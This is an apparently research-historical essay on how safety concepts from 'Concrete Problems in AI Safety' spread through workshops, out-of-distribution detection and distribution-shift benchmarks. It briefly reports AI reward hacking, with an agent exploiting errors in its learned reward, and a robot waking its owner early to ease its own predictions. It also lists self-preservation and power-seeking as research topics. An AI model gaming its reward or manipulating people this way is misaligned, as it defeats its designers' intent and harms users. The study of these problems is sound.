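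In one of the talks, Ian Goodfellow, a specialist in adversarial examples, connected reward hacking to the much larger literature on that subject. He argued that an advanced agent could inadvertently seek out adversarial examples for its own reward function, meaning situations that the function wrongly scores highly. He said that making the agent uncertain about human preferences would not be enough to prevent this, because an adversarial example can make a model arbitrarily confident in a wrong answer. If he was right, research on fooling image classifiers also applied to reward hacking, although "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had set security aside as a separate topic.

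### Specification, robustness and assurance

Amodei and colleagues had sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. In 2018 Pedro Ortega and others at DeepMind instead divided safety research by task into specification (defining a system's purpose), robustness (designing it to withstand perturbations) and assurance (monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during operation). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), also from DeepMind, had already applied the first two categories to a set of small test environments for studying problems such as side effects, safe exploration and "reward gaming".

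The organisers of the Safe Machine Learning workshop, held at ICLR in May 2019, adopted the scheme. Their abstract, *Safe Machine Learning*, lists reward hacking and side effects under specification, and safe exploration and distributional shift (renamed "adaptation") under robustness. These are the same two pairs as in the 2016 paper. Scalable oversight, a separate category in 2016, has no entry. The closest topics are monitoring, under assurance, and preference learning, which Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, lists under specification.

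The list of topics had grown. Viktoriya Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and one of the organisers, gives twelve, three of them under their 2016 names. The other nine include fairness and privacy, which the 2016 paper had set aside. Researchers also used the scheme outside this workshop. In the abstract of *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 ICML tutorial, the presenters illustrate a specification problem with a system trained on data that contain historical biases. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a series of briefs for CSET, uses the same three categories. Readers who learned the vocabulary this way would see reward hacking and biased hiring software as two cases of one problem, an objective that is a poor substitute for the intended one.

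The organisers of the Safe Machine Learning workshop used the terms in their safety sense. They described safe exploration as the search for algorithms that never fail catastrophically, even during training, and expected many problems to get worse as more advanced systems found cleverer ways to exploit a badly written objective. None of the eight organisers had co-written the 2016 paper, and four worked at DeepMind, so the vocabulary had by then reached a second group, though one already working on safety.

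The accepted papers look rather different from the call for papers. According to Krakovna, only 5 of the 35 were about long-term safety or value alignment, and 14 were about adversarial examples.

| Subject of accepted paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
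| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

Krakovna attributes the imbalance to the submissions, since half of those on near-term safety concerned adversarial examples. The organisers could choose the headings, but the submissions depended on what people were already writing. About a hundred people attended the workshop, which aimed in part to bring near-term and long-term researchers together. A panel agreed with Goodfellow's earlier point that reward gaming resembles an attack on a reward function, but heard a warning that solutions to near-term problems might be too narrow to help with long-term ones.

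The five long-term papers show what the terms could still mean. David Krueger and colleagues studied distributional shift that an agent causes itself. Their example is a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee and wakes the owner early to make the prediction easier. The statistical literature usually treats shift as something that happens to a model, but here the agent has an incentive to cause it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues trained agents in a few simple grid worlds and tested how well they avoided catastrophes in new ones. Combining several models helped, as did training a classifier to block dangerous actions. Their experiment passes the third question because it measures the harm itself, at least in a toy version.

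### Workshops built around one old term

Less than six weeks after Safe Machine Learning, ICML hosted the first of at least three annual workshops on "Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning", which used the terms in their reliability meaning. Topics in 2019 included out-of-distribution detection, calibration and robustness to distribution shift (ICML, 2019). The organisers' example of a failure is a network trained to read handwritten digits that confidently reports a digit when shown a picture of a cat. They say that self-driving cars and medical diagnosis need good uncertainty estimates, but they mention no accident in either and don't discuss more capable systems. The 2020 workshop added benchmark datasets and generalisation across time, geography and hardware (Lakshminarayanan, 2020).

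The Workshop on Distribution Shifts, held at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, is harder to classify. In the call from NeurIPS (2021), the organisers give examples of models that fail on patients from different hospitals or on people from different demographic groups, and they list criminal justice among the affected applications. Such failures can hurt people, but the organisers describe them as degraded performance and ask mainly for methods, theory and benchmarks that deal with shifts in real applications. They introduce the 2022 edition with the same words in NeurIPS (2022), and they don't mention advanced AI in either introduction.

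Both workshops had organisers who were familiar with the safety argument. Tom Dietterich, who helped organise Uncertainty and Robustness in all three years, and Percy Liang, who helped organise the 2021 workshop on distribution shifts, had both co-organised Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild in 2016. Silvia Chiappa, formerly of the Safe Machine Learning committee, joined the listed organisers of ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* in 2021. These overlaps don't make the workshops about safety, but they make it risky to infer what the organisers cared about from their calls for papers. The overlaps could mean that safety researchers moved into reliability work, or that reliability specialists helped with a safety workshop in 2016 and then returned to their own subject.

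### "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"

Two of the 2016 paper's six authors, Schulman and Steinhardt, helped write a replacement for its list. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into four areas and uses none of the five original terms as a heading. Robustness means withstanding hazards, monitoring means identifying them, and alignment means steering systems. Systemic safety covers dangers in the setting where people use a system, such as insecure software or poor decisions by the institutions in charge.

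| 2016 term | DeepMind's scheme, as applied at Safe Machine Learning | *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Specification, as "side effects" | Alignment, as "unintended consequences" |
| Reward hacking | Specification, under the same name | Alignment, as "proxy gaming" |
| Scalable oversight | No entry; closest are preference learning and monitoring | No heading; parts under alignment and monitoring |
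| Safe exploration | Robustness, under the same name | No heading; closest is advice on cautious, reversible action under alignment |
| Distributional shift | Robustness, as "adaptation" | Split between robustness and monitoring |

The treatment of distributional shift changes most, because Hendrycks and colleagues separate the 2016 paper's two requirements, putting coping with unfamiliar data under robustness and noticing failure under monitoring. For robustness, they want tests with "wild" shifts that cause large drops in accuracy rather than mild ones, and tests of agents that competently do the wrong thing, such as a digital assistant that can book a flight but picks the wrong destination. For monitoring, they want anomaly detectors with few false alarms, since operators who hear too many stop responding. They add that detectors for large images still could not reliably recognise random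 noise as anomalous.

The other renamed terms changed in scope. A side effect in the 2016 paper was typically something like the broken vase, whereas an unintended consequence is any state that neither the designer nor the system was aiming for. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of platforms that maximised clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment and addicted many of their users. They put self-preservation and power-seeking under the same heading, though both are much closer to the fears about superintelligence that the 2016 paper had distanced itself from. They also repeat Goodfellow's argument in general form under proxy gaming. If one network learns a utility function and another is trained to maximise it, the second is rewarded for finding the first's errors, so the learned function has to be robust to adversaries.

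Hendrycks and colleagues also restrict the 2021 roadmap to problems where greater capabilities should make systems less safe, or that seem likely to become harder within the decade. This condition is close to the second of the three questions, and it would exclude an ordinary accuracy problem that shrinks as models improve. The roadmap thus keeps the safety meaning but drops most of the 2016 words, the reverse of what happened in the workshops on distribution shifts.

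The roadmap became the plan for a Workshop on Machine Learning Safety at NeurIPS in December 2022, organised by Hendrycks, Krakovna, Steinhardt, Nicholas Carlini and Dawn Song. The organisers described it differently to different readers. On the conference's page, *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, they write of "long-term and long-tail safety risks". On LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed, the announcement *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* describes it as the first workshop at a top machine learning conference, to the organisers' knowledge, to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risks.

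They also offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI and engaged with the existing arguments. Presumably they thought few authors would do this without an incentive. The prize makes papers harder to classify, because an author who discussed existential risk may already have been concerned about it or may have added the discussion only to qualify.

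Two accepted papers show how widely the topics ranged. Alex Turner, Aseem Saxena and Prasad Tadepalli studied side effects in almost exactly the 2016 sense. Their agent learns its true objective only later, and until then it must balance the reward it can see against its ability to carry out a range of future tasks. They tested the idea in two grid worlds. Sumyeong Ahn, Jongwoo Ko and Se-Young Yun worked on "long-tailed recognition", in which a classifier has many training pictures of some classes and few of others. Their method adjusts how strongly to alter the training pictures for each class, and they report results on a standard set of small pictures. They mention no harm and no stronger system in their abstract. The organisers had used "long-tail" to describe risks from rare and extreme events, whereas the long tail in this paper is the set of classes with few pictures.

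### Eight calls compared

The table covers the wording of calls and abstracts from 2016 to 2022, with repeated editions together where the framing stayed much the same.

| Workshop | 2016 terms used | Other words for the same problems | Accidents or more advanced systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable ML in the Wild, ICML 2016 | None | Novel inputs, adaptation, monitoring | Costly failures; AI "beneficial in the long run" |
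| Reliable ML in the Wild, NIPS 2016 | Distributional shift | Awareness, value learning, monitoring | Systems that grow in autonomy and complexity |
| Reliable ML in the Wild, ICML 2017 | Distributional shift, reward hacking | Value alignment, monitoring | High-stakes applications only |
| Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NIPS 2017 | Distributional shift | Agents that "hack" rewards, "meaningful oversight" | Developing AI capabilities |
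| Safe Machine Learning, ICLR 2019 | Reward hacking, side effects, safe exploration | Adaptation for distributional shift | Catastrophic failure; more advanced systems |
| Uncertainty and Robustness, ICML 2019 and 2020 | Distributional shift | Out-of-distribution detection, calibration | Neither; cars and medicine as applications |
| Distribution Shifts, NeurIPS 2021 and 2022 | Distribution shift | Domain generalisation, subpopulation shift (2021) | Neither; loss of performance in applications |
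| ML Safety, NeurIPS 2022 | None | Robustness, monitoring, alignment | Long-term risks; existential risk in the forum announcement |

Distributional shift appears in five of the eight rows. Apart from the 2017 mention of reward hacking, it is the only term that organisers used without referring to advanced systems or catastrophic failure. Reward hacking appears by name in two rows. Side effects and safe exploration appear only at the Safe Machine Learning workshop, and scalable oversight appears in none of the rows. Eight rows are too few to show a trend, and the workshops share so many organisers that the rows are hardly independent.

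Part of the explanation may be that workshop organisers have to fill a day with submissions. Many researchers already worked on distributional shift. Those studying safe exploration were in reinforcement learning, which is only one part of machine learning. In 2016 hardly anyone outside a few research groups could have submitted a paper on scalable oversight.

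## How did out-of-distribution detection use the safety argument?

Amodei and colleagues wanted models that notice when they are performing badly, so that they can act conservatively or ask a person for help. Four months later, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made part of this goal measurable. Their paper, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a simple way to tell whether a classifier has probably made a mistake or has received an input from outside its training distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection". Work under that name has since grown into a subfield with dozens of methods.

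Dan Hendrycks, who later led the 2021 roadmap, and Kevin Gimpel cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" twice in the first paragraph of their ICLR 2017 paper. The first citation supports the claim that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel then warn that such classifiers could "cause serious accidents", and describe a diagnostic model that never flags a difficult case for a person to check. The second citation supports the claim that estimating when a model is in error is "of great concern to AI Safety". Their argument closely follows the one in the 2016 paper, including the medical example, and it appeared at a main conference within a year.

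### Turning confidence into an alarm

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. Write $f_k(x)$ for the logit of class $k$ on input $x$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The baseline score is the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability. For example, if a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks gives a picture logits of 5, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so "cat" gets 148.4 out of 152.1, or 98%. A second picture with logits of 2, 1 and 0.5 gets only 63% for its top class. With a threshold of 80%, the detector accepts the first picture and flags the second.

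Hendrycks and Gimpel did not trust the probability itself. When they fed random noise to a network that had learned handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%. But correct answers on familiar pictures usually got even higher probabilities, so the misleading numbers still provided a useful ranking.

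AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input scores above a random unfamiliar one, measures the quality of that ranking. If four familiar pictures score 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four unfamiliar ones score 0.97, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50, the familiar picture scores higher in twelve of the sixteen pairs. The AUROC is therefore 75%, where guessing would give 50%. A detector that flags every score below 0.80 catches three of the unfamiliar pictures and raises one false alarm. It misses the picture at 0.97, which is the kind of silent failure that worried Amodei and colleagues. Catching that picture too would require a threshold above 0.97, which would also flag three of the four familiar pictures.

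Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the score on error detection, which picks out the classifier's mistakes on ordinary test inputs, and on OOD detection, which picks out inputs from another source. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC was 93% for mistakes and 95% for photographs from a scene dataset. Results on language tasks were less consistent. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC for detecting weblog text was 61%.

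A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 5% of its test pictures, so about 5% of random alarms would be genuine. Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over all thresholds. For mistakes on CIFAR-10 this was 43%, far better than random, but a person checking the flagged pictures would still find that the network had classified many of them correctly.

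The 2016 paper asked for something very close to error detection, yet most of the well-known later methods are for OOD detection. Convenience was probably part of the reason. According to *A Unified Survey*, earlier work on anomalies often relied on poor or proprietary data, while Hendrycks and Gimpel reused existing datasets as the unfamiliar inputs, so anyone with two public image datasets could then run a test.

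### Four better scores

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, changed how the score is computed without changing the trained network. Their method, ODIN, first divides all the logits by a large number called the temperature, for instance 1,000. It then shifts every pixel slightly to raise the top probability, whereas an adversarial attack shifts pixels to make a network fail. The shift tends to raise that probability more for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones.

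Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures passed, then measured the share of unfamiliar pictures that also passed, known as FPR95 (lower is better). With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and crops from another photograph collection as the unfamiliar data, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. In a harder test, with a hundred familiar classes and a different network, it cut FPR95 only from 82.7% to 57.3%. The researchers had tuned ODIN on 1,000 pictures from each unfamiliar collection, which a deployed system could not do, although they found that the choice of tuning pictures hardly mattered.

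Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, objected to that tuning and looked inside the network instead. Just before the output, a network represents each input as a list of numbers called features, written here as $h(x)$. Lee and colleagues computed the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary within classes. Their score is

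$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

so an input far from every class average scores low. This is the Mahalanobis distance, in which a deviation counts for more in a direction where familiar inputs vary little.

They tried it on CIFAR-10, with pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. At the same 95% threshold, the baseline detected 32% of the house numbers and ODIN detected 87%. The new distance detected 55% on its own and 96% once they added an ODIN-style pixel shift and combined features from several layers, so much of the gain came from the additions.

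The next method, from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), changed the training by teaching the classifier to give every class the same probability on a large collection of unrelated pictures. None of these were the unfamiliar pictures used in the test. The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. But when a network trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 had to flag CIFAR-10 pictures, which look much the same, AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%.

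"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" also reversed the ODIN paper's definition of FPR95. It set the threshold so that the detector caught 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then counted false alarms on familiar ones. This version is more useful for preventing accidents because the designer first decides what share of dangerous inputs the detector may miss, then measures how often the system stops needlessly. FPR95 figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

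In 2020 a fourth method used information that softmax throws away. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a two-class network that outputs 10 and 5 is exactly as confident (99.3%) as one that outputs 5 and 0. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, kept the overall size of the logits by computing an energy:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

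The negative energies of the two outputs are about 10.0 and 5.0. Familiar inputs tend to have larger logits, so their negative energy is higher. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Using negative energy instead of top probability reduced the share of unfamiliar inputs that passed as familiar from 51% to 33%, averaged over six collections. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six collections, so the size of the improvement depends a good deal on the metric.

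### What the introductions promised

By 2022 there were enough methods to need a common test platform, and *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collected 35 of them in one codebase. The table compares the justifications given in the six papers' introductions.

| Work | Reason given in the introduction | Accident or application named |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016 | Unflagged errors could "cause serious accidents" | Wrong medical diagnoses |
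| Liang and colleagues, 2017 | "Practically important for visual recognition tasks" | Visual recognition only |
| Lee and colleagues, 2018 | Good uncertainty estimates are "indispensable" | Self-driving cars, secure authentication |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2018 | Models could ask for help or use "a more conservative fallback policy" | Unknown diseases, sensor failure |
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | Essential in "safety-critical applications" | Identifying rare diseases |
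| Yang and colleagues, 2022 | Unfamiliar inputs "can affect ML model safety" | None |

Only Hendrycks and Gimpel describe something going wrong and someone being harmed. The later papers mostly name a setting where errors would matter, without describing an accident. Apart from self-driving cars, their introductions don't mention more autonomous future systems. The safety argument had become noticeably shorter by 2022, although these six well-known papers are not a random sample and are hardly independent, since Hendrycks or Yixuan Li co-wrote five of them.

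Citations of the 2016 paper are a poor guide to this change. Liang and colleagues cite it when they say the need for classifiers to be aware of uncertainty on new kinds of input is "well documented", but Amodei and colleagues had argued for this need much more than they had documented it. Lee and colleagues cite it for the use of neural networks in real-world systems, but the papers they cite for their two examples are about deliberate attacks, a topic the 2016 paper had set aside.

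The outlier exposure paper doesn't cite "Concrete Problems", but its introduction includes both responses that Amodei and colleagues suggested, asking for human help and acting cautiously. The Future of Life Institute funded the work, and Thomas Dietterich, one of its authors, had co-organised the first Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop. Outlier exposure is closer to AI safety than ODIN, although counting citations would suggest the opposite.

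### What a benchmark counts as unfamiliar

The tests changed less than the methods did. OpenOOD has nine benchmarks, four of them for OOD detection itself. For CIFAR-10, it includes "near" unfamiliar pictures, which show new kinds of object in a similar style, and "far" ones, such as handwritten digits and textures. Yang and colleagues wanted to correct some problems with earlier testing. Some researchers had reported only the datasets on which their method did well, and scores on some benchmarks already exceeded 99%, so further gains meant little.

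They also define OOD inputs narrowly. In most tasks, and especially in image classification, an OOD input must belong to a class absent from the training data. They removed 1,207 pictures from one unfamiliar collection because the pictures showed objects from CIFAR-10's ten classes. The aim is to catch inputs "to which the model cannot or does not want to generalize". Handling inputs that belong to a known class but look different falls under a neighbouring field, OOD generalisation.

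This definition excludes the 2016 paper's speech recogniser example, because noisy recordings contain the same words as clean ones but sound different. The recogniser could confidently mistranscribe every sentence without receiving any input that counts as OOD under this definition. The following table compares the two requests.

| Input | Model's answer | Response that Amodei and colleagues wanted | Correct response on a standard OOD benchmark |
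|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | No alarm | No alarm |
| Familiar | Wrong | Alarm | No alarm |
| Known class, changed appearance | Right | No alarm | Usually not tested |
| Known class, changed appearance | Wrong | Alarm | Usually not tested |
| New class | Always wrong | Alarm | Alarm |

They agree fully only in the first and last rows. Hendrycks and Gimpel's error detection task covers the second row, and researchers have since moved towards the middle rows. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compares nearly 40 methods on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K and adds a "full-spectrum" setting for considering detection and generalisation together.

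Benchmarks also differ from a control room in how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one input in a thousand is unfamiliar and a detector matches ODIN's headline result. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would catch about 96 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, but it would also raise false alarms on 5% of the 99,900 familiar ones, or 4,995 inputs. An operator would get roughly 52 false alarms for every real one. AUROC doesn't change when unfamiliar inputs become rarer, so a detector can score extremely well on a benchmark and still raise too many false alarms to be useful in a control room.

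The benchmarks also don't test what a system does after it detects an unfamiliar input. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described responding properly to an unfamiliar situation as a mostly unexplored challenge for learning agents. Lee and colleagues proposed a different use for their detections. Once the detector finds examples of a new class, the system computes their average features and adds the class to the classifier. This makes the classifier more capable, but it doesn't make it more cautious before the class is added.

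Yang and colleagues refer to both "ML model safety" and "the broader model reliability community" in the same introduction, apparently seeing no tension between the two. Their benchmarks belong with reliability under the third question set out earlier, whether the metric tracks the harm. The baseline paper is a mixed case because it names an accident and measures the model's own errors, but nobody acts on an alarm in any of its experiments.

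### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues, mainly from New York University, challenged the premise of this whole line of work in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). They point out that softmax-based scores show whether a model is unsure which known label to assign, and feature-based scores show whether an input has unusual features. Neither is the same as whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network trained only to separate cars from trucks need not learn what makes a dog different from both. If a dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the network will confidently classify it as a truck.

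They demonstrated this with a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. On dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the network represented dogs much as it represented cats. They also ran larger tests on 14 models trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. With softmax probability, energy and two similar scores, on average more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures passed as familiar at the 95% threshold. The large gains that earlier researchers reported on small pictures had evidently not solved the problem.

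To test how much a better score could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, information that no real detector has. Even this "oracle" could not separate them completely. With the largest model, which was trained on internet-scale data, its error was still over 5% in the hardest comparison. They call this error irreducible for any feature-based method, which is a little too strong, because their oracle could draw only a straight boundary and a more flexible one might do better. Real detectors did much worse than the oracle, partly because the features that identify one kind of unfamiliar picture are often useless for another.

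Several popular remedies fail for related reasons. Some researchers train many networks, or use Bayesian statistics, to measure uncertainty about what the model has learned. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, but unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible, so with enough data the method gets worse at detecting them. Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

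Modelling the familiar data directly has the same flaw. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example in which familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar values follow one of the same width around 2. A detector based on a perfect model of the familiar curve would flag −3 as unfamiliar because it is very improbable, even though −3 is about 3,000 times more likely under the familiar curve than under the unfamiliar one. Detection requires the ratio of the two probabilities, which can't be calculated without some idea of what the unfamiliar data look like.

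They found the same weakness in BART, a language model from 2020. Trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, BART was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data. On two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI, more than 95% and 92% of the examples passed as familiar. A detector that raised alarms at random would let 95% through at that threshold, so the scores did no better than chance on SNLI. BART is small by today's standards and was used here only as a classifier, so the result is weak evidence about current systems that write open-ended text.

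A model's failure to flag SNLI examples is also less alarming than it looks, because SNLI poses the same task as BART's training data, with the same three answers, and the model may well answer correctly. Li and colleagues count every unflagged example as a failure because they ask where an input came from, whereas Amodei and colleagues asked whether the model was performing badly. These two criteria also give different results on ImageNet pictures that contain several objects. Models have low confidence on these pictures, which Li and colleagues treat as a defect because the pictures are familiar. But it is reasonable for a model to ask a person for help when it can't determine which object to name.

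The criticism therefore applies only partly to the 2016 request. Uncertainty about the label is a fairly good substitute for the chance of being wrong, and in that respect the baseline score was closer to the original aim than the benchmarks researchers later built around it. A network that confidently classifies a dog as a truck fails on either view, and no confidence threshold will catch that error.

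Li and colleagues still name model safety as a purpose in the first sentence of their abstract. They begin their history of the field with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which they describe as "a call to action" to build methods robust to distribution shifts. Such robustness is the 2016 paper's other requirement, that a model should continue to perform well on new data.

Results from Li and colleagues suggest that detecting a shift in the data can conflict with coping with it. They trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with outlier exposure, then tested both on altered pictures of the same ten classes. Outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes in most tests, but it lowered accuracy on the altered pictures by over 10%, because the network had learned to be unsure about a wide range of inputs. Li and colleagues advise designers to choose deliberately between the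 two goals. They expect many users to prefer a model that copes when pictures are noisy or scans come from an unfamiliar hospital.

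## Did research on accuracy under distribution shift come from safety?

Research on accuracy under distribution shift mostly did not come from safety. Amodei and colleagues asked for models that notice their own failures and often perform well on new data, but statisticians had been working on the second problem since at least 2000. Between 2019 and 2021, four benchmark papers helped bring the subject into the main tracks of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Only one of them cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The problems in the other three came from statistics, from speech and vision research, or from engineers whose models had failed in use. Still, funders concerned with AI safety paid for two of those three, so the two fields are less separate than the citations suggest.

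### Reweighting the old data

Under covariate shift only the mix of inputs changes, so a statistician can estimate a model's average error on the new data from old labelled data, by importance weighting:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 when the model $f$ makes a mistake and 0 when it is right.

Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 1,000 labelled patients, 900 young and 100 old. The model misdiagnoses 18 of the young patients and 20 of the old ones, so its overall error is 3.8%. The hospital wants to use it in a clinic where 90% of patients are old. To estimate the error there, the hospital gives each old patient in the test a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each young one a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. The weighted error is (20 × 9 + 18 × 1/9)/1,000, or 18.2%. The hospital has learned,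 without any new diagnoses, that the model would be much less accurate at the clinic.

The method becomes unreliable when the two populations barely overlap. If only one of the 1,000 patients had been old, that patient would have a weight of 900. The estimated error would be about 90% if the model had misdiagnosed that patient and close to zero otherwise. Amodei and colleagues described this variance problem.

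Their warning that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption matters more for safety. Suppose a new illness with the same symptoms as a familiar one reaches the clinic. The formula still gives 18.2%, because it uses only the hospital's old diagnoses and the kinds of patients who turn up, and neither has changed. Only correct diagnoses from the clinic would reveal this silent failure.

### Training on several domains

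Amodei and colleagues also suggested training a model on several distributions at once, hoping that if it worked well on all of them, it would work well on a new one. One of the team had found that this worked for speech recognition. Machine learning researchers already called the problem domain generalisation, where a domain is a source of data such as one hospital or one style of picture. In a related problem, domain adaptation, the model is also trained on unlabelled examples from the new domain.

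*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) traces domain generalization to papers from 2011 and 2013. "Concrete Problems" itself cites work on domain adaptation, including a 2014 paper by Hana Ajakan and others on "domain-adversarial" networks, which learn features that don't reveal which domain an input came from. The safety paper thus drew on a literature that already existed.

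Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who worked at Facebook AI Research, wanted to know how much a decade of methods designed for distribution shift had achieved. They built DomainBed, a testbed with seven collections of pictures, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. They compared eight of these methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training pictures and ignores which domain each came from. They trained 45,900 networks.

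The special methods hardly helped. Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, and the best of the eight, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. CORAL trains a network toward features that have the same average and variation in every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing each method's settings, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of them. Their ordinary training also beat the best published results on four collections, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They suspect that larger networks, altered copies of the training pictures and careful tuning explain this, and they don't claim to have refuted the earlier papers. Differences this small are also unreliable. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and random seeds did not reproduce its published results.

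One dataset, Colored MNIST, is designed to violate the covariate shift assumption. A digit's colour helps predict its label, but how well depends on the domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the training domains, none of the special methods beat ordinary training's accuracy of 52.0%. When they used labelled pictures from the hidden domain instead, invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2%, against 58.5% for ordinary training. A method can evidently help with this kind of shift, but the designer needs labels from the hidden domain, which a deployed system lacks.

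Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reach a conclusion close to the 2016 paper's warning. They argue that every method relies on the assumption that something stays constant across domains, that nobody can test this assumption, and that "only time can tell" whether it was a good choice. They compare this to Newton's theory of gravitation, which nobody can prove either. The comparison is fair as philosophy of science, but it leaves out the harm a failed prediction can do in a hospital, where it means a wrong diagnosis rather than useful evidence for a physicist. They hope for "fairer, safer, and more reliable" systems and mention self-driving cars and hospitals, but they don't discuss accidents or cite the 2016 paper.

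### Snow, blur and noise

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test with milder changes than altering a picture's style. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage, such as snow, fog, motion blur and heavy compression, to ImageNet's test pictures at five levels of severity. Researchers are supposed to train on other data, so that the damage is new to the network.

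Some kinds of damage are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ as the error rate at severity $s$, the score is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7%. ResNet-50 scores lower because it makes fewer errors even on clean pictures (23.9%, against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error first, ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, which means that corruption increased its error slightly more than AlexNet's on average.

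An example with partly invented numbers shows how both scores can be true. If fog raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 80% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 61%, ResNet-50 makes about a quarter fewer mistakes in fog. But its error has risen by 37.1 points, slightly more than AlexNet's 36.5. Some later designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, the largest network in the comparison, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative score of 80.1%.

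Hendrycks and Dietterich compare machine vision with human vision, which copes well with snow and blur. They also point to speech research, where street noise and background chatter had long received more attention than deliberate attacks, and cite a collection of noisy test recordings from 2000. The speech recogniser in "Concrete Problems" that fails on noisy recordings is an example of this older engineering problem.

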